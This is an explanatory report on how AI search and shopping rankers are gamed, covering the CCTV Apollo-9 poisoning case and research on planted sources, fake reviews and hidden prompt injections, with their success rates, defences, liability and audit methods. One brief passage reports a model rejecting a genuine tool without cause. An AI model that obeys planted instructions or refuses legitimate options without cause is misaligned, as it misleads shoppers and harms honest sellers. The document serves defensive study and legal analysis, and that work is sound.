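# Who is accountable and liable when AI rankers are manipulated

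## How an AI ranking is gamed, and who is involved

An AI ranker uses a machine-learned model to determine which items a person sees and in what order, or which items a written answer names. Search engines, chatbots, online shops and employers' screening tools all use them. A place near the top brings customers or job interviews, so outsiders try to win one with planted articles, fake reviews and instructions hidden in web pages. When they succeed, others lose out, and the law has to decide whether responsibility falls on the people who gamed the ranking, the company that runs the ranker, or the company that built the underlying model.

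In a widely reported case, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV used its yearly consumer-rights show, the 315 Gala, on 15 March 2026 to present the Apollo-9, a fictitious smart wristband with "quantum entanglement" sensors and "black hole-level" battery life. According to CCTV's text of the story, in 环球网's *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”?*, an industry insider invented the wristband and bought a program called the Liqing GEO Optimization System on an ordinary shopping site. GEO stands for generative engine optimization, work that aims to get a product or source into AI-written answers, and it can be honest or deceptive. The insider typed in the invented specifications, and the program produced more than ten promotional articles, with made-up user feedback and a forged score that put the wristband first in its industry.

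He had the program post two of the articles to accounts he had set up. Two hours later he asked a chatbot how good the Apollo-9 was. The chatbot described the invented sensors and battery, recommended the wristband to older users and health enthusiasts, and drew on an article from that morning. Over three days he posted eleven more pieces: eight "expert reviews", two "industry rankings" and a "user review". Then he asked for a smart health wristband recommendation without naming a product, and two chatbots put the Apollo-9 high on their lists.

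Anyone who asked about the Apollo-9 by name could get only what the insider had written, because the web held nothing else about it. Chatbots are easy to manipulate on niche topics where they have little data, as Qing Xiao, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, points out in The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers*. The open question matters more to competitors, because an invented wristband on the list takes a place that a real one could have had. It is unclear whether that result required the eleven additional articles, since CCTV reported no attempt at the open question before they were published. Some retellings also blur the timing. Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, says that two models recommended the wristband within hours and that the broadcaster's reporters invented it. City News Service's *Faked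 Data Fools AI* (2026) follows CCTV's sequence and is the safer English account.

The demonstration is limited evidence. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, describes it as a stunt that the insider staged at CCTV's behest during a coordinated official campaign about "AI poisoning". CCTV named none of the chatbots. According to Cheng, ByteDance said that its chatbot Doubao was unaffected, and Alibaba said the same of the "core reasoning capability" of its Qwen model. Alibaba's reply doesn't rule out that Qwen's answers were manipulated, because the articles only had to turn up in a search. The demonstration also used only a handful of questions, which is too few to show how often such manipulation works.

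The Star reported that a day after the broadcast, most chatbots had corrected their answers, but some users were still getting the fake wristband. Such manipulation also happens outside China. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain explains that he wrote a single article about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs and put it on his own website, which gets little traffic. ChatGPT and Google's AI were soon presenting him as the champion. According to the headline of Germain's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, this took twenty minutes.

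Businesses pay to have AI rankings manipulated. One agency head told CCTV that his firm had served more than 200 clients in a year and could get any of them into the top three on any platform, though this is a sales pitch and may be exaggerated. The man who runs the Liqing program, whom CCTV identified only as Li, said that an AI answer about phones has room for five brands, ten at most, and that a brand that can't get a place can still pay to smear a rival that has one. Chinese regulators have begun to react. In October 2026, Shenzhen's market regulator fined a small GEO agency 50,000 yuan over mass-produced fake rankings, according to IT之家's *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款* (2026).

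### Three stages, and where each trick acts

A ranker that writes answers usually works in three stages: it retrieves candidates, orders them, and composes a response from the top results. In Google's AI features, according to its guide for website owners, ranking systems fetch relevant pages from the search index, often for several related queries that the model generates from the original question, and the model then writes an answer from what those pages contain. *Position*, a paper by Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) for the machine-learning conference ICML, describes the selection in more detail. A quick search, for instance by keyword, collects a manageable set of candidates. A finer measure of relevance then orders them, and only the top few go to the model. A shop's ranker can take its candidates from a catalogue and an employer's from job applications, and either may produce a shortlist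 instead of a paragraph.

Planted content can affect an AI ranking only if the ranker retrieves it. Agencies can't be sure that it will, so they produce many versions of one claim to match the different ways people phrase a question, and spread them over sites that rankers tend to cite. Wen and colleagues observe that academic researchers mostly skip this step, assuming that the doctored text is already among the candidates and measuring only its effect from there.

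Planted content affects what the model writes as well as what it retrieves, because a claim that appears on many pages looks like agreement. Lian Yunbo of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, calls a crowd of sources that all copy one origin "synthetic consensus" in the Beijing Youth Daily (北京青年报) investigation *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026). He compares the manipulation to stocking the model's reading room with doctored material, and distinguishes it from poisoning at the training stage, where false material alters the model itself. The two-hour turnaround and the cited article indicate that the Apollo-9 case involved planted sources rather than training. This distinction matters considerably for responsibility because the model provider controls what goes into training, while the pages that reach the model at answer time depend on whoever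 runs the search.

Fake reviews and clicks change the order of candidates. Search engines rank pages partly by signs of user engagement, and shops rank products by sales and reviews, so a person who buys reviews or clicks is faking evidence of popularity. The product may already have been a legitimate candidate that ranked low. A small rise in rank can have a large effect because the model receives only the candidates above a cutoff. An item that moves just above the cutoff enters the answer and displaces another.

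The websites an AI answer cites can change even when nobody is manipulating it. Wen and colleagues gave seven OpenAI and Gemini models 30 pairs of questions that had the same meaning but different wording. With the Gemini models, every rewording changed which websites the answer cited. A competitor that disappears from an answer overnight therefore has reason to suspect manipulation, but the disappearance alone does not prove it.

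Hidden instructions act on the last stage. A hidden instruction, also known as an indirect prompt injection, is text that someone places in a page, link or document so that a model treats it as a command, such as "always recommend this brand". It works because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the contents of a web page as one stream of text and does not reliably keep them apart. Wen and colleagues cite a Microsoft report of such commands inside "Summarize with AI" links, which steered assistants towards particular companies. The user delivers the command by clicking the link, so the manipulator does not need to get a page retrieved or ranked highly.

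Tracing an answer back to its cause is harder than the three stages suggest. Wang Sheng, who runs the copyright department of the news site People's Daily Online, told Beijing Youth Daily (北京青年报) that an answer may not display all the sources that shaped it. He added that a low-grade promotional article may enter a system's library and remain only noise.

### Manipulation and its neighbours

An unexpected name at the top of an answer can have causes other than manipulation, some innocent and some objectionable in another way. The model may be wrong. Germain distinguishes the familiar problem of chatbots making things up from what he did, which was to supply a falsehood on purpose. If the model made the error unaided, there is no manipulator to pursue, and any claim has to be against the companies behind the system.

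The seller may also have paid the operator, meaning the company that offers the ranker to users or uses it to make decisions. Paid placement is lawful in principle, but consumer-protection rules such as those of the US Federal Trade Commission require a label. An operator that takes the money and omits the label is itself deceiving users. Cheng recalls that Chinese search companies such as Baidu have come under scrutiny for blurring the line between paid and ordinary results. An operator can also favour its own goods. Google's spam policies also apply to its own properties, but this is a limited safeguard because a company that writes the ranking criteria can promote its products without spam. In both situations the operator knows why the item is on top, whereas a manipulated operator typically does not, and much of the legal difficulty comes from that lack of knowledge.

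Of the practices close to manipulation, honest optimization is the hardest to tell apart from it, because operators themselves encourage it. On 15 May 2026, Google (2026) announced its guide to appearing in AI answers. According to PPC Land (2026), the company clarified on the same day that its spam policies also cover those answers. The policies define spam as "techniques used to deceive users or manipulate our Search systems", which does little to clarify what counts as manipulation.

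Wen and colleagues offer a more usable test. They argue that honest and malicious actors both seek visibility in the answer, but only the honest ones keep to truth and verifiability. Honest actors state facts more clearly, add legitimate citations and make relevant evidence easier to find, while malicious ones use fabricated statistics, fake endorsements or injected commands. An investigator therefore has to look at a seller's methods, because wanting to rank higher is not evidence of wrongdoing. Fu Zhong, a former prosecutor who now works in legal communications, says in 北京青年报 that the one question is whether any of the information is untrue. Flattering falsehoods count as much as smears. The newspaper gives the example of an obscure liquor brand that small websites rated above Moutai and Wuliangye without any basis. Several AI platforms then listed it among China's ten leading brands.

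The case of a boiler maker in the Chinese city of Qingdao is harder to judge than those of the liquor and the Apollo-9. According to The Star, the company bought a six-month package from a GEO firm, which had AI write articles around chosen keywords and posted them from thousands of accounts. The company came top when users asked AI assistants for boiler brands. It is a real company, and the articles may have contained nothing false about its products, so each article might pass Fu's question on its own. Verifiability is harder to satisfy. If the accounts posed as independent customers or reviewers, they were fake endorsements, and a reader who compared the articles would only have been checking the agency's work against itself. If the posts had all carried the manufacturer's name, the campaign would have been honest. The published facts do not show which it was, but it is hard to see why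 the firm would use thousands of accounts except to make the articles look as if they came from many different people.

Other standards cover the boiler campaign more easily. Xie Yongjiang, a professor at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, regards GEO content as "stealth advertising", because China's advertising law requires that people can recognise an advertisement as one. On that view, even accurate articles may be unlawful. Google's policies likewise treat mass-produced pages of little value as spam, whether or not they are true. A claimant therefore can't prove deception just by showing that a competitor broke a platform's spam rules.

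Hidden text is a second doubtful area. Google prohibits white text on a white background when its sole purpose is to manipulate the search engine, but permits text that is accessible only to screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind users, though most visitors see neither. Under Wen and colleagues' test, a hidden caption that correctly describes a photograph passes because it is true and anyone can compare it with the picture. A hidden command to recommend a product fails because it doesn't state a fact that could be true. If a seller hides an accurate list of product features in white type, the list would pass on truth but probably fail on verifiability, since the customers and rivals who might contradict it never see it.

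### Liability and accountability

Liability is a legal duty to stop the conduct, repair the harm or pay money, and a court or authority can enforce it. Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences, whether or not anyone is compensated.

A company can be accountable without being liable. Google's policies give the example of an educational website that hosts sponsored reviews of payday loans, supplied by an outside firm that distributes the same page across the web. If the page is there mainly to profit from the site's good standing, Google may lower it in results for users outside the European Economic Area. The site may have broken no law and owe no one money, but to regain its position it has to justify itself to Google through a reconsideration request. This duty is private, and Google decides whether the site has met it. Eligible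 sites can then take the dispute to mediation, where Google has to defend its decision, but a mediator, unlike a court, cannot order Google to change it.

### The parties in a typical case

Suppose a seller of air purifiers hires a marketing agency to get its products recommended by an online shop's AI assistant. The agency publishes invented comparison tests on outside websites, buys reviews, and puts a hidden instruction in the product description. This makes the agency a manipulator, someone who feeds the ranker deceptive material to change its ranking. How far the seller shares that role depends on what it ordered and what it knew.

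The shop is the operator, which the EU's AI Act would call a "deployer" because it uses an AI system. It licenses the language model inside its assistant from an AI company, the model provider. With a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, one company usually fills both roles. Shoppers ask the assistant for a good purifier, receive the seller's name, and buy a worse machine than they would otherwise have chosen. The displaced rival is a competing manufacturer whose purifier the assistant would have named. It loses the sale and may not learn why.

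Each party that the victim might blame for the loss can deny responsibility. 北京青年报 describes three such defenses: the brand can blame its agency, the agency can say it only optimized content, and the platform can say it passively collected what was on the web. The model provider can also say that it neither picked the pages nor ran the shop.

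## How often manipulation works, and what operators can foresee

Negligence depends on what a careful company would have foreseen and what it could have prevented. A platform that says it passively collected what was on the web therefore has a good defence only if it could not have foreseen or prevented the manipulation. Researchers have been gathering evidence on both foreseeability and prevention since 2024, and the manipulation success rates they report range from 0% to nearly 100%. Much of this variation comes from which model they tested and whether they assumed that the doctored page had already reached it.

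### The experiments of 2024

Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, gave Meta's open model Llama-2 a list of ten fictitious coffee machines and asked for an affordable one. The model almost never recommended a machine priced at $199. They used an algorithm to compose a string of near-gibberish and added it to that machine's description, after which the machine usually came first over 200 runs. When they shuffled the product list between runs, the string improved the machine's rank only about 40% of the time, though a string composed for shuffled lists did much better. The algorithm needs access to the model's inner workings, which an ordinary seller doesn't have with a commercial chatbot.

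Pfrommer and colleagues overcame that obstacle in the same year by having a second model write instructions for a product page, read the target model's answers and revise the instructions. Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, puts the cost of their experiments at about $15 to $450, depending on the AI provider.

The first serious warning to operators came from Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, which the machine-learning conference ICLR published in 2025. They tested Microsoft's Bing Copilot and the AI search engine Perplexity, both live products. They advertised invented cameras, books and news stories on 50 web pages, some of which contained hidden instructions. When Bing chose between their cameras and real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm, it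 recommended the invented cameras 34.0% of the time without hidden instructions and 59.4% with them. It recommended the real cameras 57.9% of the time.

The researchers' questions told the search engine to look on their own website, which no shopper would do. So they put an instruction on their laboratory's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, which already ranked well in searches for the laboratory. Both search engines followed it in ordinary searches, in all 28 runs they counted. An instruction on one page could also promote or censor a different page, though on Bing this worked at most 25% of the time. In 80% of those successes, Bing did not mention the page containing the instruction, so a seller could plausibly deny involvement.

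In March 2024, Nestaas and colleagues reported the problem to the companies they thought were vulnerable. Microsoft acknowledged it and began building protections, so it can hardly argue that later uses of hidden instructions were unforeseeable.

### Why sellers attack although all of them lose

In another test, Nestaas and colleagues asked the search engines to choose among four competing products and varied how many of the four pages carried an attack. A seller did better by attacking, however many others were already doing so. But as attacks multiplied, every product was recommended less often than when nobody attacked, and Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model they reached through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by a move that leaves all of them worse off if everyone makes it.

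Hu models the dilemma with two sellers of equivalent products who share a market worth 1 in each period. An attack costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*. If only one seller succeeds, it takes the whole market. If both succeed, they split a market that has shrunk to a fraction β of its value because users trust the answers less. Suppose *p* is 0.6, β is 0.4 and *c* is 0.05. If only one seller attacks, it expects 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.75. Its rival keeps its half only when the attack fails, so it expects 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. If both attack, each expects 0.072 from the cases where both succeed, 0.24 from those where it alone succeeds and 0.08 from those where both fail, which leaves 0.34 after the cost of the attack.

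| | Rival does not attack | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller does not attack** | Seller 0.50, rival 0.50 | Seller 0.20, rival 0.75 |
| **Seller attacks** | Seller 0.75, rival 0.20 | Seller 0.34, rival 0.34 |

The seller and the rival each do better by attacking, whether or not the other does. When both attack, they end up with a combined 0.68 instead of 1. Of the missing 0.32, 0.10 is the cost of the attacks and 0.22 comes from the loss of trust.

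Sellers who compete repeatedly might refrain from attacking if each threatens to attack forever once the other does. With these numbers, the threat works only if sellers value the next period's profit at least 61% as much as this period's. Sellers must also notice each other's attacks. Hu assumes that they do, but concedes that real sellers see only rankings, citations and traffic, which makes restraint harder to enforce.

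In the model, a defence deters attacks only if it lowers their success rate a long way. If sellers value the next period's profit at half of this one's and the other numbers stay the same, attacking pays at success rates of both 95% and 60%. Restraint becomes the better choice only below about 23%. Cutting the rate from 95% to 83% even makes attacking slightly more attractive, because the sellers' later attacks on each other do less damage. Penalties work more predictably. At a success rate of 60%, even a single attack is unprofitable if effort and fines cost the attacker more than 0.30.

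Real markets have more than two sellers, and their products differ. But the incentive to manipulate rankings is ordinary enough that an operator should expect attacks wherever they are easy and a recommendation is worth money.

### What the tests of 2026 found

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the highest recent success rates in *Controlling Output Rankings in Generative Engines for LLM-based Search*, using a method they call CORE. They collected Amazon's top ten results for 200 products in each of 15 categories and tried to promote the last item in each list by adding text. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3, all models from 2024 and 2025. The last item never reached the top five without added text, but it came first 80.3% of the time on average with the best-performing text. Some of that text imitated a customer review, and by an automated measure of fluency it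 read almost as naturally as an ordinary product description.

Jin and colleagues gave the doctored text directly to the model. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, tested seven published attacks in a full chain of retrieval, reordering and writing, using Amazon product data and a small Alibaba model, Qwen3-8B. They doctored the text of the product that the ranker had placed tenth and counted how often it reached the final three recommendations. Kumar and Lakkaraju's method succeeded about 1% of the time. Standard instructions telling the model to abandon its task worked about 44% of the time when the researchers supplied the page directly, but 15% in the full chain, because the extra text made the page a poorer match for the shopper's query. Pfrommer's method dropped from 57% to 40%. CORE did best, at 47% for its review-style text and 54% for a version that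 imitates a shopper's reasoning and repeats the shopper's query, which helps the search find it.

These rates may be too high for a real shop, which also has ratings and sales records that an attacker can't fake by editing a product description. Yin and colleagues also chose a model they knew to be vulnerable. Their comparison still suggests that an ordinary search pipeline stops many clumsy attacks without any special defence but does little against fluent ones.

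*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of models. It tested 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, with up to three of the ten search results replaced by planted ones. An attack succeeded if the answer recommended the planted product or service. The success rate averaged 13.4%, ranging from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. The type of attack mattered as much as the model.

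| What the planted material did | Average success | Highest rate for any model |
|---|---|---|
| Hid instructions in the page | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hid false facts in the page | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| Put the claim only in the search summary | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| Imitated one authoritative source | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Faked agreement among separate sources | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Faked an authority and sources citing it | 37.2% | 75.0% |

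Manipulation succeeded more often as the number of seemingly different sources rose, but repeating one source added nothing. This fits the Apollo-9 campaign, which used fake reviews, rankings and user feedback. The test assumes that the planted pages reach the search results, so the percentages apply only when they do.

The low figure for hidden instructions is good news for operators, but it covers only instructions inside web pages, not those in the "Summarize with AI" links that Microsoft reported. Microsoft's report also bears on what operators can foresee, because it describes companies using the technique commercially.

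Manipulation can succeed more often when the attacker keeps revising a page. In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) saved the pages that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 had found for four questions about restaurants, hotels and tours. They edited one page to promote a real business, gave the set back to the model and let an automated attacker revise the edit up to 20 times. The business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials, but on the first attempt in only 12. Without any edits, it never came first in 160 runs.

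The overall 50% somewhat overstates the attack's success, because 32 of the trials used only techniques that had done well earlier. In the trials that covered all 23 techniques, the success rate was 43%, with 61% for Haiku and 26% for Sonnet. When the researchers replayed the winning edits in fresh sessions, the edited pages kept first place 80.5% of the time. These results don't show that the pages would do as well in a live search.

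Visible text that falsely presented a ranking or endorsement as fact succeeded in 83% of trials, compared with 17% for visible instructions, which Sonnet sometimes flagged. In one trial, the attacker added invented review figures to a tour operator's own website. While the business ranked second, Sonnet's answer attributed the figures to the company, saying it "markets itself as" top-rated, but once the business ranked first, the answer stated them as fact.

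There is less evidence from live systems. According to Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026), a researcher invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products. Like the Apollo-9 demonstration, this shows that manipulation can work in a live product, but not how often it does. The laboratory studies do not measure what share of everyday answers manipulators have altered.

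### Scam shops in chatbot answers

A test by the company Podqi comes closer to what shoppers see. As Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about 151 brands: where to buy them, whether they shipped abroad and what their regional websites were. It counted answers that showed a risky site, such as one that impersonated a retailer, revived a defunct one or sold knockoffs. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers with a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned against it.

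These figures measure exposure to bad sellers, but they do not show that anyone manipulated the chatbots. A fake shop may appear because its owner planted material for AI systems, or because the model mistook a convincing copy for the original. Podqi's questions about regional websites were especially likely to bring up risky sites, and an honest brand may have no regional site for the chatbot to find. To establish manipulation, an investigator would have to trace why each site appeared.

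The distinction matters less to what an operator can foresee. Small brands were the most likely to lose their place to a scam site, so an operator that reads the results knows to check questions about them. It can compare a shop's web address with the brand's official one whether or not the scammer did anything to influence the answer.

### What defences achieve and cost

Operators can screen text before the model reads it. Yin and colleagues tried three ready-made filters, two from Meta and one from Alibaba. One of Meta's filters caught most of the crude instructions without flagging innocent pages, but all three missed CORE's texts almost every time. After the researchers trained that Meta filter on examples of the attacks, using only 104 shopping queries, it detected all seven kinds of attack.

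The improved filter also raises false alarms. When one document in ten was doctored, about 29% of its warnings were wrong. Doctored pages may be much rarer in practice. The published rates imply that the filter flags roughly 4% of clean pages, so if one page in a thousand were doctored, it would flag about 44 clean pages for each doctored page it caught. A shop that automatically removed every flagged page would then displace more honest sellers than the manipulators did. The filter had also seen the same kinds of attack in training, so the results don't show how well it would detect a manipulator who changes style.

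Operators can easily add warnings to their instructions to the model. Chen and colleagues added advice to examine and compare sources, based on published security guidance, and manipulation succeeded less often but still sometimes worked. They also tried OpenClaw, a ready-made agent framework, which protected two models but made Gemini 3 Flash more susceptible to fake authorities. An operator therefore can't assume that a safeguard that worked with one model will work with another.

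Models that resist manipulation can also reject genuine options. In a side test, Chen and colleagues asked models which add-on skills for AI agents to install. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had resisted every attack in the main test, rejected the genuine OpenClaw in 8 of 10 cases without any manipulation. By contrast, two GPT models accepted fabricated skills in 17 of 18 cases.

Another defence, from *ANTIDOTE* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, November 2026), changes what counts as evidence. The researchers collected products and reviews from the Chinese shopping platforms JD and Taobao. Only about 20% of the sampled review text described a concrete feature of the product. When they added sentences of empty praise to the lowest-ranked product's reviews, its rank rose, and adding more raised it further. Their defence extracts claims about specific features and merges those that mean the same thing, so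 a hundred reviews that praise the battery count the same as one. It also runs extra searches for products with features that were rare among the first results.

Hou and colleagues report that ANTIDOTE reduced manipulation and improved recommendations across a plain model and four shopping agents. Its extra searches and review processing add work to each recommendation. Merging also discards useful information, since a hundred independent buyers who report the same fault are better evidence than one. ANTIDOTE does not check whether claims are true, so a single specific lie about battery life passes through it.

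Operators can counter a specific lie by looking for independent confirmation, and Caville and colleagues suggest discounting a ranking that only one page asserts. That would help against a seller that praises itself on its own website. It could backfire against a campaign that fakes agreement, the kind of attack that fooled models most often in the test by Chen and colleagues. To benefit from corroboration, an operator has to confirm that the sources are independent by checking who owns the sites, when the articles appeared and whether they share an origin. No study here tests how well these checks work or what they cost.

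### What a careful operator can foresee and stop

Foreseeability is now the easier part of a negligence claim to prove. By December 2026, the operator of a search engine, chatbot or shop can't credibly claim it didn't expect hidden instructions, fake reviews, forged authorities or coordinated articles. Researchers have published on all of them, and the Apollo-9 broadcast made planted articles national news in China. A claimant doesn't have to show that the operator predicted the particular page or product. A small shop that licenses its assistant has a better excuse than Microsoft for missing a research paper, but less excuse for ignoring fake reviews on its own site.

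What an operator can prevent depends on the attack. It can reasonably be expected to stop most crude instructions in pages, because several current models already resist them and a separate filter catches many of the rest. It can also keep empty praise from raising a product's ranking. Before it picks a model, it can test the candidates against planted sources. The gap between models, from 0.8% to 31.4%, is large enough that choosing the weaker one without testing, or keeping it after a bad result, would be hard to defend. A court that weighs the burden of a precaution against the harm it prevents would probably find the burden of these steps small.

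No available defence reliably recognises fluent falsehoods, such as a believable review, a precise but invented statistic, or a set of fake sources that look independent. Blocking everything doubtful would hurt honest sellers, so an operator cannot reasonably stop all of these falsehoods before anyone complains. It can still limit the damage, for example by writing "the company says" before a seller's boast, or by refusing to name a best product when all the evidence is only a few days old. Once a rival identifies a false page and supplies proof, the difficulty of finding such pages among millions no longer excuses the operator for continuing to use it in answers.

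## Proving the manipulation and measuring the loss

A rival has to identify a false page to get it removed from an operator's answers. To get compensation, it also has to show that the page changed the ranking and that the change cost it money. In the air-purifier example, the displaced manufacturer would work through five steps, each depending partly on records that other companies hold.

| Step | What an outsider can do | What requires someone else's records |
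|---|---|---|
| Save the answers | Record the full text, citations, time and account settings | The answers that real shoppers received |
| Repeat the question | Ask it many times, in many wordings, for several weeks | The questions shoppers ask, and how often |
| Trace the sources | Copy and compare the cited pages | Pages the model read but did not cite |
| Find who placed them | Compare texts, dates and site owners | The names and payments behind the accounts |
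| Rerun without them | Give a similar model the same pages minus the suspect ones | A full rerun of the operator's own search and ranking |

The manufacturer should first ask the shop in writing to keep its logs. The shop may otherwise delete them on a schedule, and it may replace the model within months.

### Why one screenshot proves little

Suppose the shop's assistant would normally name the manufacturer's purifier first in 30% of its answers, and the planted pages have cut that to 10%. Another brand then comes first 90% of the time with the manipulation, compared with 70% without it. If a shopper asks once and takes a screenshot showing another brand on top, that result is only about 1.3 times as likely with the manipulation as without it. The screenshot also leaves out the earlier conversation and the pages the model read, either of which might explain the result.

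AI answers to the same question vary a great deal by chance. In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) put 32 questions about phone plans, sports goods, electronics and property to ChatGPT, Gemini, Google AI Mode and Perplexity, up to ten times each. Two answers to the same question within 24 hours shared, on average, 32% to 43% of the websites they cited, depending on the subject, and 33% to 48% of the brands they named.

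Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, found that two runs of the same question cited exactly the same websites at most about 8% of the time. He also repeated 200 questions about running gear every ten minutes for four hours. The websites' shares of the citations still fluctuated, even though the web had little time to change. In one sample, Tom's Guide received 9.5% of the citations (95% interval 5.5% to 12.5%) and Runner's World 6.0% (4.0% to 8.0%), so the apparent lead could easily have been chance.

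Wording adds to the variation. When Wen and colleagues reworded questions, the Gemini models changed their citations every time, GPT-5.4 for 83.3% of the question pairs, and GPT-4o for 13.3%. Wen and colleagues never asked a question twice in the same words, so some of these changes are probably the ordinary variation that Schulte and Sielinski measured. A manufacturer that compares an answer from March with an April answer to a differently worded question can't tell whether a difference comes from chance, the wording or manipulation.

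### Asking enough questions, and the right ones

Wen and colleagues propose an audit that an outsider can carry out. The auditor picks questions covering different topics and purposes, puts them to several AI search engines on a fixed schedule, such as daily for two weeks and then weekly, and records every answer and citation. Wen and colleagues estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 queries would cost $50 to $300 for search results alone, or $325 to $975 if GPT-5.4 also writes the answers. A rival would need those answers to see who gets recommended.

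A single dispute needs fewer queries. Schulte and colleagues advise running each question at least seven times a day to track brands and eight to track sources, over two to four weeks. Asking twenty questions eight times a day for two weeks produces 2,240 answers and costs about $73 at the GPT-5.4 rate. The expert who defends the results in court will cost far more. These prices are for the interfaces that AI companies sell to developers, which may not give the same answers as the consumer app, so the manufacturer should save a smaller sample from the app as well.

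The choice of questions can determine the result. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (Martinez, 2026) cites a test in which GPT-4o-mini named a product in 334 of 336 answers when the question already contained its name, but in only 26 of 784 answers to open questions. The paper also constructs an example in which one system scores higher when a fifth of the questions are open and another scores higher when four-fifths are. A claimant could therefore pick the questions on which its product does worst, and a defendant those on which the claimant's product does best. The two sides should fix the list of questions before anyone sees the answers. Ideally the list would match what shoppers type, which only the shop knows.

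### From the cited pages to whoever placed them

Planted pages can disappear once their owner hears of a complaint, so the investigator has to copy them at the same time as the answers. Sielinski stored the text of each cited page with a checksum, a code that is computed from the text and changes if anyone alters a word. The same method would help a claimant show that its copy matches the page on the day it was saved. Some websites block automatic copying, and his software could not read videos or PDFs, so someone has to save all of these by hand.

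A citation does not prove that the page influenced the answer. The model may have taken the recommendation from elsewhere and cited the page afterwards. Martinez adds that copies of a page or the model's own memory can supply the same claim. The cited pages are therefore possible influences that the investigator still has to test.

The operator can search more thoroughly for the texts that may have caused a wrong answer. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGOrigin, a method that starts from a question and the wrong answer it received. It sorts the operator's stored texts by similarity to the question and feeds them to the model in batches to see which reproduce the wrong answer. It then scores each text on how closely it matches the question and how strongly it pushes the model towards that answer, and separates the likely causes from the rest. In tests on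 seven datasets and 15 kinds of attack, it identified the planted texts with high accuracy.

RAGOrigin needs access to the operator's document store but not to the model's inner workings, so a shop that licenses its model can't point to the model provider as an excuse for not tracing planted text in its own catalogue. But the method assumes that someone has already recognised the answer as wrong, which is easier when a chatbot names the wrong chief executive than when it recommends a mediocre purifier.

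To find who placed a page, outsiders can look for the same invented figure on several sites, articles that all appeared in one week, and sites with a common owner. The publishing platform's login and payment records usually contain the names of the people behind the accounts, but a claimant can seldom get those records without a court or a regulator. Under *Norwich Pharmacal*, a 1973 House of Lords ruling, English courts can order a third party that became mixed up in wrongdoing, even innocently, to identify the wrongdoer. In the United States, a claimant can often sue an unnamed "John Doe" and subpoena the website. A false page that praises a competitor doesn't prove that the competitor ordered it, because a marketer who earns commission on each sale could have written it unasked. The invoices and messages of any agency the competitor hired are better evidence.

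### Rerunning the ranking without the suspect pages

The decisive test is to generate the answers with and without the suspect pages. Martinez says the question, the model, its settings and the order of the remaining pages must stay the same. The investigator must also decide beforehand whether to put other pages in place of the removed ones, since a model may use a page differently depending on its position in the list. The investigator should record which product each answer names first, rather than count citations of the removed pages, which fall to zero even if the recommendation stays the same.

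If the other pages are held fixed, the test covers only the stage at which the model writes. The operator has to block the suspect pages and run the search again to learn what shoppers would have seen, because other pages then compete for the vacant places. An outsider can't do this on the shop's system. An outsider can give saved pages to the same model or, through some developer interfaces, exclude named websites from a search, but neither method reproduces the shop's catalogue, sales data and instructions. The EU's Digital Services Act gives some researchers access to data from the largest platforms, and courts can order disclosure in some cases. Otherwise the manufacturer depends on the shop's cooperation.

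The manufacturer can also wait for a website to delete the planted pages and compare the answers before and after. Martinez warns that the search engine and competitors' pages may have changed in the meantime. The comparison is more convincing if the manufacturer recovers on the questions that the planted pages addressed and stays level on the others.

An investigator who removes pages one at a time can miss the manipulation. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tests the influence of each piece of information by removing it and regenerating the answer four times. By its definition, a page that only reinforces an answer the model would give anyway has no influence. The Apollo-9 campaign consisted of thirteen articles. If an investigator removed any one of them, the other twelve might still be enough to produce the recommendation, so every article could look harmless when tested alone. The investigator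 should therefore remove the whole set first and then look for the most important pages.

*FunnelAudit* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found the same difficulty among the parts of a recommender. Its test system collects candidates by nine routes, such as overall popularity or similarity to what the user already liked, then merges the lists, ranks the remaining candidates and shows the top ten. In one case, *Mary Poppins* did not make a user's top ten. Switching off one route, which had not found the film, changed nothing. Switching off three other routes also left the film out. Switching off all four lifted it to sixth place, because the first route had been supporting competing films.

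Their audit tries every combination of parts to find the smallest set of other changes that makes a given part decisive. Across 258,809 cases from three public datasets, switching off one part at a time found only 0.36% to 7.45% of the responsible parts that the full audit found. Between 90% and 98% of the missing items stayed missing whatever the researchers switched off, so these parts did not explain their absence.

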